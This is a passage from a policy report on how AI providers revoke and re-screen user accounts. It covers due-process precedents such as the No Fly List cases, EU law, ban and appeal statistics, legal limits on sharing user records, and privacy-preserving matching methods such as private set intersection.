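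### Secret records and the No Fly List

*Mathews* assumes that the person can see the evidence. The No Fly List litigation is the closest precedent for people who cannot. People on the list may not board flights to, from, within or over the United States. Officials could add someone on "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest.

Ayman Latif, a former US Marine, could not board his flight home from Egypt in 2010. He missed the medical evaluations for his disability benefits, which fell from $899 a month to nothing. Raymond Knaeble, a plaintiff in the same lawsuit, lost a job offer in Qatar because he could not get home for a medical examination, and eventually spent 12 days travelling from Colombia to California. Both men used the government's complaints procedure and received letters that gave no reasons and neither confirmed nor denied that they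 were on the No Fly List. If they had gone to an appeals court, the judges would have reviewed the government's file without showing it to them.

Brown ruled in June 2014 that this violated due process. The plaintiffs' interest in travel and the government's interest in security were both strong, so the risk of error decided the question. Because the standard of proof was so low and the government gave no reasons, she wrote, simple factual mistakes would probably go uncorrected. She cited the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, whom the government put on the list in 2004 through human error. Officials took her off soon afterwards but did not discover the original mistake until 2013, and in the meantime she lost a visa because of related entries.

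Brown required the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and to give reasons that would let them submit relevant evidence. She did not order it to reveal secrets. It could provide an unclassified summary or show the classified reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance. If it thought even a summary would be dangerous, it had to decide case by case whether to withhold it, and a court had to be able to review the decision.

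The government changed its procedure for the No Fly List in 2015. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government removed seven plaintiffs from the list and sent the rest letters explaining why they were still on it. In *Kashem v. Barr*, Judge Raymond Fisher (2019) wrote that travellers now receive confirmation that they are on the list, the criterion they meet, a summary of the evidence where security allows, and a chance to reply. The head of the Transportation Security Administration then makes a decision, which a court can review.

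Fisher's court found this sufficient for the four remaining plaintiffs, or thought that any shortcomings had not affected the result. One of the four had received a single sentence of reasons, saying that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his trip to Yemen in 2010. The judges had read the classified file and were satisfied, but the man could only explain his trip without knowing which part of it had raised concern. The ACLU (2019), the civil liberties group that represented the four, noted that none had ever been charged with a crime and that each had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

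In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously held, in *FBI v. Fikre*, that removing a person from the No Fly List does not by itself end their lawsuit, because the government might list them again for the same conduct. Similarly, if an AI provider reopens an account without explaining what went wrong, the customer cannot tell whether the next check will close it again.

AI providers sometimes withhold reasons so as not to teach rule-breakers how to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable for monitoring, and Brown's remedies suggest how to handle it. A provider could tell a customer that it believes he lives in an unsupported country without revealing that it inferred this from his computer's clock. He could then reply with a lease or a residence permit. In disputed cases, the provider could let an outside reviewer see the signals under a duty of confidentiality, much as a lawyer with security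 clearance sees classified files. The concern hardly applies to records checks, since a customer who learns which sanctions entry he matched cannot use that knowledge to get off the list.

Secrecy is harder to overcome when the government holds the evidence. It can invoke the state secrets privilege, which may keep a plaintiff from seeing relevant information even during a lawsuit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016).

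### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union places some of these duties on companies directly. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries and places more duties on some types of service than on others. A hosting service stores information that users provide. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public at the user's request, as a social network does.

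Article 17 requires hosting services to give a user reasons when they suspend or close an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks their terms. The service must state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term concerned, whether it used automated means, and how the user can seek redress. The explanation must be specific enough for the user to use those remedies effectively. The notice that Anthropic sent Belo would probably not have met this standard.

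Online platforms have further duties, from which small companies are mostly exempt. Under Article 20, they must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision to withdraw access. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, so the platform cannot rely on software alone. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, which normally has 90 days to decide. If the body sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. The platform must take part in good faith, but the body's decision is not binding, so the platform can still refuse to reopen the account.

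Chatbots do not fit these categories well. A private conversation with a model does not spread anything to the public, but a feature for publishing a chat or an app to the web might. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes only "some aspects" of Claude.ai as within the DSA's scope and does not list them. It mentions that Anthropic's search supplier blocks particular web addresses, which suggests that web search is one of them. A developer who uses only the API may have no rights under these articles.

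Even users of a covered feature face a second obstacle, because Articles 17 and 20 of the DSA apply to decisions about information that a user provides. A provider that closes an account because its owner was sanctioned or moved to Minsk is not objecting to anything the owner wrote or uploaded. A user could argue that a false address given at sign-up is information that breaks the terms, but the articles are plainly about content moderation. The DSA therefore protects someone banned for an offensive post better than someone banned because of a false match.

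### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits status-based revocation better because it covers decisions about people, not only content. It protects individuals, so a company that loses its account cannot rely on it.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or member state law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An EU sanctions law might bring a revocation under the second exception, but a US sanctions list would not, because it is neither EU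 nor member state law.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever its software recommends. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, neither company would have had to answer for the decision, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

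Many providers buy their screening from contractors, so the judgment could apply to those contractors. For example, if a screening company's software gives an Irish customer a 0.98 match with a sanctioned person and the AI provider closes every account that scores above 0.95, the contractor's score decides the outcome. The customer could then probably demand an explanation and a human review from both companies. This would change if an analyst at the provider compared birth dates and sometimes cleared customers with high scores. In a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal made a similar distinction and found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic.

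The harder question is whether losing a chatbot account affects someone seriously enough. Uber's drivers lost their income, and a freelance programmer who depends on Claude could make a similar argument, but someone who uses a free account to plan holidays probably could not. The Court of Justice has not settled whether losing an AI subscription is serious enough.

Even when Article 22 does not apply, the GDPR lets people request the data a company holds about them, learn where it came from, and have errors corrected. The company normally has a month to respond and can extend this by two more months. In a 2025 case that began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy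 must let a regulator or court weigh the claim. People can also sue for compensation if a breach of the GDPR harms them.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Companies would still have to provide human review on request. The change would make it easier for providers to close accounts automatically, so the quality of the appeal would matter more.

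### What ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic appears to publish more about its bans than most AI companies do, in a transparency hub it last updated in July (Anthropic, 2026). The table adds three ratios to the hub's figures.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
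| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become better at finding mistakes on appeal. It began its identity checks in April 2026, which could have given some users a new way to prove their case. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

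The totals also cannot show how often Anthropic wrongly revokes access because of someone's status, since they combine every ground for a ban, from fraud and child abuse material to living in an unsupported country. Anthropic's description of its February 2025 and August 2025 figures mentioned only the Usage Policy. By January 2026, the description also covered its terms of service and Supported Region Policy, so part of the later increase may reflect a broader count.

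If 1% of the bans in the first half of 2026, or 114,000, were for status, the published figures would be consistent with a proven error rate for those bans of anywhere from zero to 37%. The rate would be zero if none of the 42,000 overturned bans were for status and 37% if all of them were.

The overall error rate cannot be determined either. If every mistaken ban had led to a successful appeal, Anthropic would have been wrong in about 0.4% of cases. If people who did not appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, it would have been wrong in 10.6% of cases, or about 1.2 million times. The first assumption is too optimistic because some innocent people give up or never see the notice. The second is probably too pessimistic because somebody running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. Reviewers can also wrongly reject an appeal, or grant one because the user sent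 new information that no reviewer could have had when the account was banned.

Powell faced the same difficulty in 1976, when the parties in Eldridge's case quoted reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only certain appeals. He considered the figures relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage.

A provider could measure its errors by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of its bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they checked 1,000 status-based bans and found 30 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3%, give or take about one percentage point. Publishing the number of bans, appeals and reversals on each ground would take even less work, since the provider presumably already records why it closed each account.

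Anthropic could also publish how long appeals take. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would have taken about 66,000 hours to review, or roughly six months of work for 70 full-time reviewers. Prompt human review is therefore affordable for a company of Anthropic's size, although ten minutes might not be enough for a disputed chain of ownership.

Comparisons with other providers are difficult because providers publish different information. OpenAI describes some groups of accounts it has banned for malicious use, but it does not appear to publish the total number of bans alongside appeals and reversals. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, an unsigned campaign page, collects official figures from several platforms, with a warning that they are not directly comparable. Anthropic's European report can't be used to break down its worldwide totals, because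 it covers a different period and only moderation on the parts of Claude.ai within the DSA's scope.

The Federal Select Agent Program sets a better example. It reports how many people the FBI found to be barred, on which legal grounds, how many appealed and how many succeeded. The report is easy to compile because there are 18 cases a year, but a provider with millions of bans could produce the same breakdown from its own database.

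## Sharing records about users: legal limits and ways to match without disclosing names

The Federal Select Agent Program can screen researchers closely because federal law lets the FBI check them against files that their laboratories are not allowed to see. AI providers have no comparable arrangement. Records about their users still pass from governments to providers, from providers to governments, and between providers, and each route has its own legal limits.

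### From governments to providers

Sanctions and export-control lists are public, but criminal records are harder to obtain. The FBI releases criminal histories only to organisations, such as banks and schools that are hiring staff, that are entitled to them under federal law or a state law the FBI has approved. AI providers do not appear to be entitled to them, so they depend on commercial background checks and employers.

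Governments keep other lists secret. If officials gave providers the No Fly List to screen against, people could find out whether they were on it by opening an account and seeing whether the provider closed it.

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) regularly sends thousands of financial institutions a confidential list of people whom investigators suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Each institution has two weeks to search its accounts and report any match, and it may not tell the customer. The name is only a lead, so the institution does not have to close the account, but it may consider the name when deciding whether to keep the customer.

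A similar scheme for AI would let investigators find a suspect's account without publishing the name. It would also recreate the problem in the No Fly List cases, because a customer who lost an account this way could not learn the reason or contest it. A safer version would bar the provider from acting on the name and require the government to issue an open order if it wanted the account closed.

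The information governments share privately with AI companies mostly concerns attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists unnamed "intelligence partners" among the sources that help it find misuse. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, where companies would probably exchange information about threats and brief the government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a senior official said there was no timeline for setting it up, as the Washington think tank FDD (2026) noted. In a separate group that the White House announced in July, AI developers and essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI systems find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Neither plan would give providers notice that a customer has changed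 employer or been convicted.

### From providers to governments

OpenAI and Anthropic both report, in general terms, that they share information about users they have banned. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) write in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the company bans such accounts and shares insights with partners "where appropriate". In one 2025 case, Anthropic gave the authorities technical indicators of an attack (Anthropic, 2025). In a later espionage case, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities over ten days.

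Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. It uses the same wording, saying that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Neither company appears to publish how many users' names it has handed over, or to whom.

In the United States the main legal limit is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. A company that stores or processes data for the public may not volunteer a customer's messages or account records to the government unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the customer's consent, an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and the need to protect the company's own rights or property. Otherwise the government needs a subpoena, court order or warrant. The act predates chatbots but probably covers most of them.

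The act restricts giving anyone the contents of messages, but it lets a provider give account records, such as a name or email address, to another private company. It sets stricter limits on giving those records to the government. Under this act alone, Anthropic could more easily tell OpenAI than the FBI that it had banned a particular customer.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies more freedom to share signs of cyberattacks, such as the address of a malicious server, with the government or each other. It overrides other laws and protects companies that share, but they must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The act lapses on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed an extension through 2035 as part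 of the annual defence bill, and that 35 business associations want the final version to keep it.

The 2015 act fits reports of stolen passwords or phishing sites well, but not reports of resignations or share sales. A provider that discovers a customer has a new Chinese parent company would therefore need another legal basis for reporting it. Banks have a duty to report suspicious customers, and the law protects them from lawsuits over the reports and forbids them to tip the customer off. AI providers have such a duty only in particular cases, such as when they freeze a sanctioned customer's credit.

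### Between providers

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The three companies founded the forum, an industry non-profit, with Microsoft in 2023. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of 'fraudulent accounts'* reports that Anthropic identified the companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. This corroboration suggests that providers already share information about suspicious accounts,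 at least informally.

The sharing is narrow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested that companies could usefully share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and all startups are outside the forum, so a user its members banned could go to any of them.

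Companies can also share information by publishing it. Anthropic's September report gives the online aliases of some suspected hackers and describes their methods, partly so that other developers can recognise them on their own platforms. A public report also reaches startups, but the hackers can read it too, and a company that publishes an innocent person's details cannot make them private again.

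### Section 314(b) and the missing equivalent for AI

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, but a bank that takes part must register with FinCEN every year, check that the other bank has also registered, keep the information confidential and use it only for a few purposes. One of these is deciding whether to open or keep an account, so the section gives banks a legal basis for re-screening customers using another institution's information.

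In return, the bank gets a safe harbour from liability under federal law, state law or a contract for sharing the information or for not telling the customer. The section does not require the bank that receives the information to do anything. If Bank A tells Bank B that a customer's transfers look suspicious, Bank B can investigate and still keep the customer.

AI providers cannot use section 314(b), because it covers only financial institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programmes. The closest proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks.

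| | Section 314(b) | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Schiff and Banks's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can share | Registered financial institutions | Private companies generally | Private companies generally |
| What they can share | Suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing | Signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them | Information on listed AI security risks, such as theft of a model by China or help with biological weapons |
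| What it protects against | Liability under federal law, state law or contract | Most lawsuits over the sharing, and antitrust law | Antitrust law only |
| Main conditions | Yearly registration, confidentiality, limited uses | Removing unrelated personal information | Good faith and a security purpose, which the company must prove |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Due to lapse on 11 December | Not in force |

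If Anthropic banned a hacking group and told OpenAI and Google, the bill would protect that exchange of information, provided that each recipient used the information for security and had internal controls against other uses. But that protection does not extend to "boycotting", so it would not clearly cover an agreement that all three companies must ban anyone whom one of them bans.

A separate paragraph of the bill protects agreements to limit the "use" of AI to reduce the listed risks, if the companies first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. A joint ban on hacking groups might qualify, although Schiff and Banks seem to have been thinking mainly of delayed releases. A joint ban on people who had moved to an unsupported country would not qualify. The bill also does not address privacy, so a company could comply with it and still break the data-protection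 laws described below.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026 was introduced on 23 July (AIP, 2026). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an effort to pass a narrow exemption through the annual defence bill, which would also renew the 2015 act. By early November the Senate had not begun debating the defence bill.

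### Competition law on refusing the same customer

A provider can normally choose its customers, but it risks violating antitrust law if it agrees with competitors to refuse the same one. American lawyers call this a group boycott or collective refusal to deal. The Supreme Court once treated most group boycotts as automatically illegal. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have tended to reserve that treatment for groups that have market power or control something a business needs to compete. For other groups, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason.

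A handful of companies make the strongest models, so they would struggle to argue that they lack market power. Banning a scammer has little effect on competition, but when American developers jointly refuse to serve Moonshot AI, they are shutting out a rival. They accuse Moonshot of copying their models, which may be an excellent reason to refuse, but their agreement would still look much more like a traditional boycott than a ban on scammers would.

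AI providers might lower the risk by sharing the fact of a ban and the reason for it, then each deciding for itself what to do. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court found nothing unlawful in cement companies exchanging lists of customers who were late in paying, partly because the government had not shown any agreement about how to treat those customers.

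European law applies similar tests. In the *Asnef-Equifax* case (2006), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a shared register of borrowers in principle, as long as the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal which lender had supplied the data, and every lender could join on equal terms. An AI register run by five leading developers could easily fail the first test, and could also fail the last if it excluded startups.

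American officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any AI company with a specific concern. But the 2014 policy statement that officials rely on covers technical signs of cyberattacks and does not offer the same assurance about sharing customer information.

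Most antitrust experts polled in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar view of joint slowdowns in releasing AI. They opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Shared user lists carry the same risk, since five companies could ban a troublesome startup and call it a security measure.

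Guidance is currently scarce. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and the FTC has since asked the public whether new ones should cover data sharing. Even good guidance would not stop private lawsuits. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Their evidence consisted largely of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and his rivals' public replies to it. If that is enough to prompt a lawsuit, a joint list of barred customers would be an obvious target.

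The companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one for their current talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Lehane is probably right about general safety talks, but exchanging the names of particular customers carries more risk.

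### Criminal records and new purposes under the GDPR

In Europe, a provider whose sharing complied with competition law would still need a lawful reason to share personal data. Article 10 of the GDPR lets companies handle data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law specifically authorises it, so a private register of convicted users would usually be unlawful. An entry such as "tried to design a toxin" may fall under the same article, because it is an accusation of a crime.

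The regulation also limits the use of data for new purposes. If a user uploads a passport to prove their age or identity, whether the provider can pass the details to a competitor depends on, among other things, how closely the purposes are linked, what the user would expect, how sensitive the data are and how the sharing could affect the user. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who a user is, which would make it harder for the company to justify sharing the data.

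A company can sometimes share records on the basis of a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the user's interests. The regulation's preamble gives preventing fraud as an example, which supports sharing a list of scammers more than a list of people who have moved to Belarus. Whoever receives the data must normally tell the person within a month, so keeping a shared list secret would require a specific legal exception.

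### Face data in Europe and Illinois

Photographs and passport numbers are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, but a template of someone's face that a company uses to identify them is biometric data. Article 9 bans processing it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. It also forbids them to sell the scan, or to disclose it without consent except in a few cases, such as under a warrant. Anyone affected can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving any other harm. Since 2024 the law has limited each person to one recovery for repeated violations of the same kind.

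Face templates would be the best tool for recognising a banned user under a new name, but they are also the riskiest records for providers to pool. A provider that put the templates of 20,000 Illinois users on a shared list without their consent would face claims of $20 million at $1,000 per user, or $100 million at $5,000. The act exempts banks that are subject to federal financial privacy law, but not AI companies.

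### When a shared list becomes a credit bureau

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more than loans. It applies to organisations that regularly collect information about people's character, reputation or conduct and supply it to others for certain decisions. One of those decisions is whether a consumer "continues to meet the terms of the account", which is close to what re-screening checks. The act does not cover a company that reports only its own dealings with a customer, so Anthropic could probably tell OpenAI about a ban without being covered. An organisation that collected bans from several providers and distributed them might well be covered. The act protects only individuals, so it would not help a banned company.

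The operator would then have to use reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". It would normally have 30 days to investigate a dispute and would have to delete anything it could not verify. It could not report most negative information after seven years, although convictions have no such limit. A provider that refused somebody because of the list would have to tell them so and explain how to contact the operator.

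Sergio Ramirez's case shows how these duties apply to matching. In 2011 a Nissan dealer in California refused to sell him a car because his credit report from TransUnion, a credit bureau, flagged him as a possible match for someone on the Treasury's sanctions list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A jury awarded more than $60 million to Ramirez and about 8,000 other people with the same kind of alert. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue over the alerts. A shared list of AI users that matched on names alone would produce the same kind of false matches.

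The risk of such lawsuits would deter some companies from running a list. Banned users would also gain a legal right, which they mostly lack today, to correction from a company they have no contract with.

### The exclusion list in *Know Your Scientist*

Feldman and colleagues propose a shared registry of bans for biological AI tools. It would cover institutions as well as users, for example a university that repeatedly vouched for people who broke the rules. The proposal is modeled on information-sharing between banks, but platforms have no equivalent of section 314(b), which protects banks that share information.

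Besides improving safety, the registry could make platforms more willing to ban users. A platform that bans a paying laboratory loses the revenue, and the ban achieves little if the laboratory can open an account with a competitor the same day. The platform may therefore hesitate to act without certain proof. If every platform can see the ban, the laboratory cannot escape it by switching to a competitor.

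The same feature makes mistakes much more damaging. Suppose 10,000 legitimate researchers each use five platforms, and each platform has a 0.2% chance per year of wrongly banning a given researcher.

Wrongful bans per year = 10,000 × 5 × 0.002 = 100

Without a registry, about 100 researchers each wrongly lose access to one of five platforms, and almost nobody loses access to all five. If every platform automatically copies the others' bans, the same 100 mistakes shut those researchers out of all five, closing 500 accounts in total. They can no longer work around a mistaken ban by switching to another platform.

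An entry can also name the wrong person even when the misuse was real. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A registry that listed the key's owner would have barred the victim from every platform. If a registry listed institutions, a mistaken entry for a university could shut out thousands of people. Feldman and colleagues require human review before a platform revokes access, which would prevent some errors, but they leave appeals to each implementer.

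The registry could grade its entries. A ban for trying to design a toxin, confirmed by a human reviewer, would carry more weight than an unresolved suspicion, and the registry would leave out bans for living in an unsupported country. Grades only help if platforms treat users with different grades differently, but a platform that earns $20 a month from a user has little reason to study the grade and may refuse everybody on the list.

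Entries could expire, perhaps after one year for a suspicion and five for confirmed misuse, unless the platform renewed them with new evidence. Credit agencies in the EU already face a similar limit. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that they may not keep records of people's release from debt longer than the public insolvency register does. The register deleted them after six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA had kept them for three years. Expiry would let some dangerous people back in, so the most serious entries would need longer terms and periodic review.

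Requiring each platform to re-verify entries would do the most good. An entry would be a reason to investigate, but not enough on its own to refuse the user. If the other four platforms caught three-quarters of the wrong entries, the extra lost accounts in the example would fall from 400 to 100. To catch them, the platforms would need to see some evidence. A platform that receives only "banned for misuse" can either trust the entry or ignore it, but sharing the researcher's actual prompts would expose unpublished work.

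Someone outside the platforms also needs the power to delete an entry, because the company that made the mistake may defend it. Cifas, which runs Britain's shared database of suspected fraud, combines several of these safeguards. Its entries usually last six years, its members must have clear evidence before adding one, and they are not supposed to refuse an applicant automatically because of one. People can complain to the company, then to Cifas, and in many cases to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is independent of both. Even so, people with Cifas entries often report losing their bank accounts and struggling to open others, which suggests that rules against automatic refusal are hard to enforce when refusing costs less.

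### Why hashed names are easy to guess

Even an accurate registry exposes personal information, because a provider checking its customers has to send their names to the registry or download everyone else's bans. Many companies try to avoid this with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards. Two providers could hash their customers' names, swap the results and look for matching strings.

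This works for matching but does not hide the names. A rival that receives a hash can guess names, hash each guess and see which one fits. Suppose it tries 20,000 first names, 200,000 surnames and every date of birth in the past century:

20,000 × 200,000 × 36,525 ≈ 1.5 × 10^14 combinations

A good graphics card can compute about 10 billion simple hashes a second, so it would finish the whole list in about four hours. Without the dates of birth, it would take less than a second. Phone numbers are no safer, since there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers.

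Adding a secret key to each name before hashing stops outsiders from guessing the names, but not the other provider, which needs the same key to produce comparable hashes. Hashed prompts are harder to guess because prompts are long and varied, but they match only if the prompts are identical, so a banned user can avoid a match by changing a comma.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a family of methods that let two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. In one version, both parties encrypt the entries, and the result is the same whichever party encrypts first.

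Each name first becomes a number *x*. The provider has a secret number *a*, and the registry has a secret number *b*. To lock a name, a party raises *x* to the power of its secret number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The order of locking does not matter, because

(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a

Suppose a provider's customers are Ana, Boris and Chen, and the registry lists Boris and Dana. This example uses a small prime, 47, and small secrets, 3 for the provider and 7 for the registry.

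1. The provider locks its customers' numbers with its secret and sends the results to the registry.
2. The registry locks each result again with its own secret and returns them in the same order.
3. The registry locks its own entries with its secret and sends those to the provider.
4. The provider locks the registry's entries again with its own secret, so that both lists now carry both locks, and compares them.

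| Name | Held by | Starting number | After the holder's lock | After both locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Provider | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Boris | Provider | 3 | 27 | 21 |
| Chen | Provider | 18 | 4 | 28 |
| Boris | Registry | 3 | 25 | 21 |
| Dana | Registry | 14 | 24 | 6 |

The number 21 appears on both sides. It was the second result the registry returned, so the provider knows Boris is on the registry. The provider also sees a 6 that matches none of its customers, but cannot work out that this is Dana. The registry sees three locked numbers and learns only that the provider has three customers. With a prime as small as 47, anybody could find the secrets by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent that is just as hard to break.

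The provider can still cheat by adding names that do not belong to its customers. If it put a million guessed names into step 1, it would learn which of them were on the registry. The registry can limit the number of queries or accept only names that carry a digital signature from an identity checker.

The method also needs exact matches. A registry entry for "Mohamed" will not match a customer recorded as "Muhammad", because the two spellings produce unrelated numbers. The provider could enter several spellings for each customer, but this would produce more false matches. Passport numbers work much better, provided that both sides have them and the user has not renewed the passport.

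Private set intersection improves a provider's legal position but leaves some legal problems unresolved. The provider still learns which of its users are on the list, so it needs a lawful basis for that under the GDPR, and the registry may still count as a credit bureau. Antitrust law is concerned with whether companies agree to refuse those users, regardless of how they identified them.

### Proving absence from a block list

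The user can also do the checking, so the provider never submits a name. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) proposes this as part of a replacement for fixed identifiers such as US Social Security numbers. The method uses a Merkle tree, which summarises a long list in one short hash.

A block list might have eight numbered slots, 0 to 7, one for each possible user. The operator writes "blocked" in slots 2 and 6 and "clear" in the others. It hashes each slot, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. The operator publishes this last hash, called the root. Changing any slot would change the root.

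Ana has slot 5. To prove that it is clear, her phone gives the provider three hashes: the one for slot 4, the one covering slots 6 and 7, and the one covering slots 0 to 3. The provider then does the following:

1. It hashes "clear" for slot 5 and combines the result with the hash for slot 4.
2. It combines that with the hash covering slots 6 and 7.
3. It combines that with the hash covering slots 0 to 3, and compares the result with the published root.

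If the two match, slot 5 must contain "clear", because nobody can feasibly find a different entry that produces the same root. The provider learns nothing about who occupies slots 2 and 6. A real tree has so many slots that each user's number is practically unique, but even with 2^256 slots, the proof needs only 256 hashes, or about 8 kilobytes.

In this simple form, Ana still reveals her slot number, and two providers could use it to recognise her. Palakodety adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the provider that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Ana proves that she has a slot, that it is clear, and that she is on a separate list of valid users, without revealing which user she is. Without the second list, a blocked user could invent a new number whose slot was clear.

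This design could support re-screening unusually well. Whenever the operator publishes a new root, the provider asks each user's software for a new proof, so it can check everyone nightly without holding names or a copy of the list. A blocked user cannot produce the proof, but neither can an innocent user whose phone is switched off, so the provider should pause access until a proof arrives rather than close the account.

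Governments list people by name, so when the Treasury sanctions someone, an organisation that knows which slot belongs to that person has to mark it. That organisation can confuse two people who share a name, just as a provider can. In Palakodety's scheme, the list's coordinator never sees the identifiers that people use with each service, but an organisation must still check people's identities when they register, and it would hold the sensitive records that the providers had given up.

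None of these methods can verify that an entry is true. If a registry lists the wrong Khalid Mehmood, private set intersection will still match him, and he will be unable to prove that he is not listed. Secrecy can also make the mistake harder to catch, because an analyst who sees only that a customer matched cannot use details such as a father's name and home city to tell the two men apart. The registry should therefore release a matched entry's details to the provider and the customer, and keep everyone else's hidden.

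## How removed users return, and what revocation achieves

Even an accurate registry stops only people who return under an identity it contains. Someone who has lost access can open a new account, buy access from a reseller, move to another provider, or run a model whose weights are public. The original provider can search for new accounts and resellers, but it has no control over its competitors, and nobody can recall a downloaded model.

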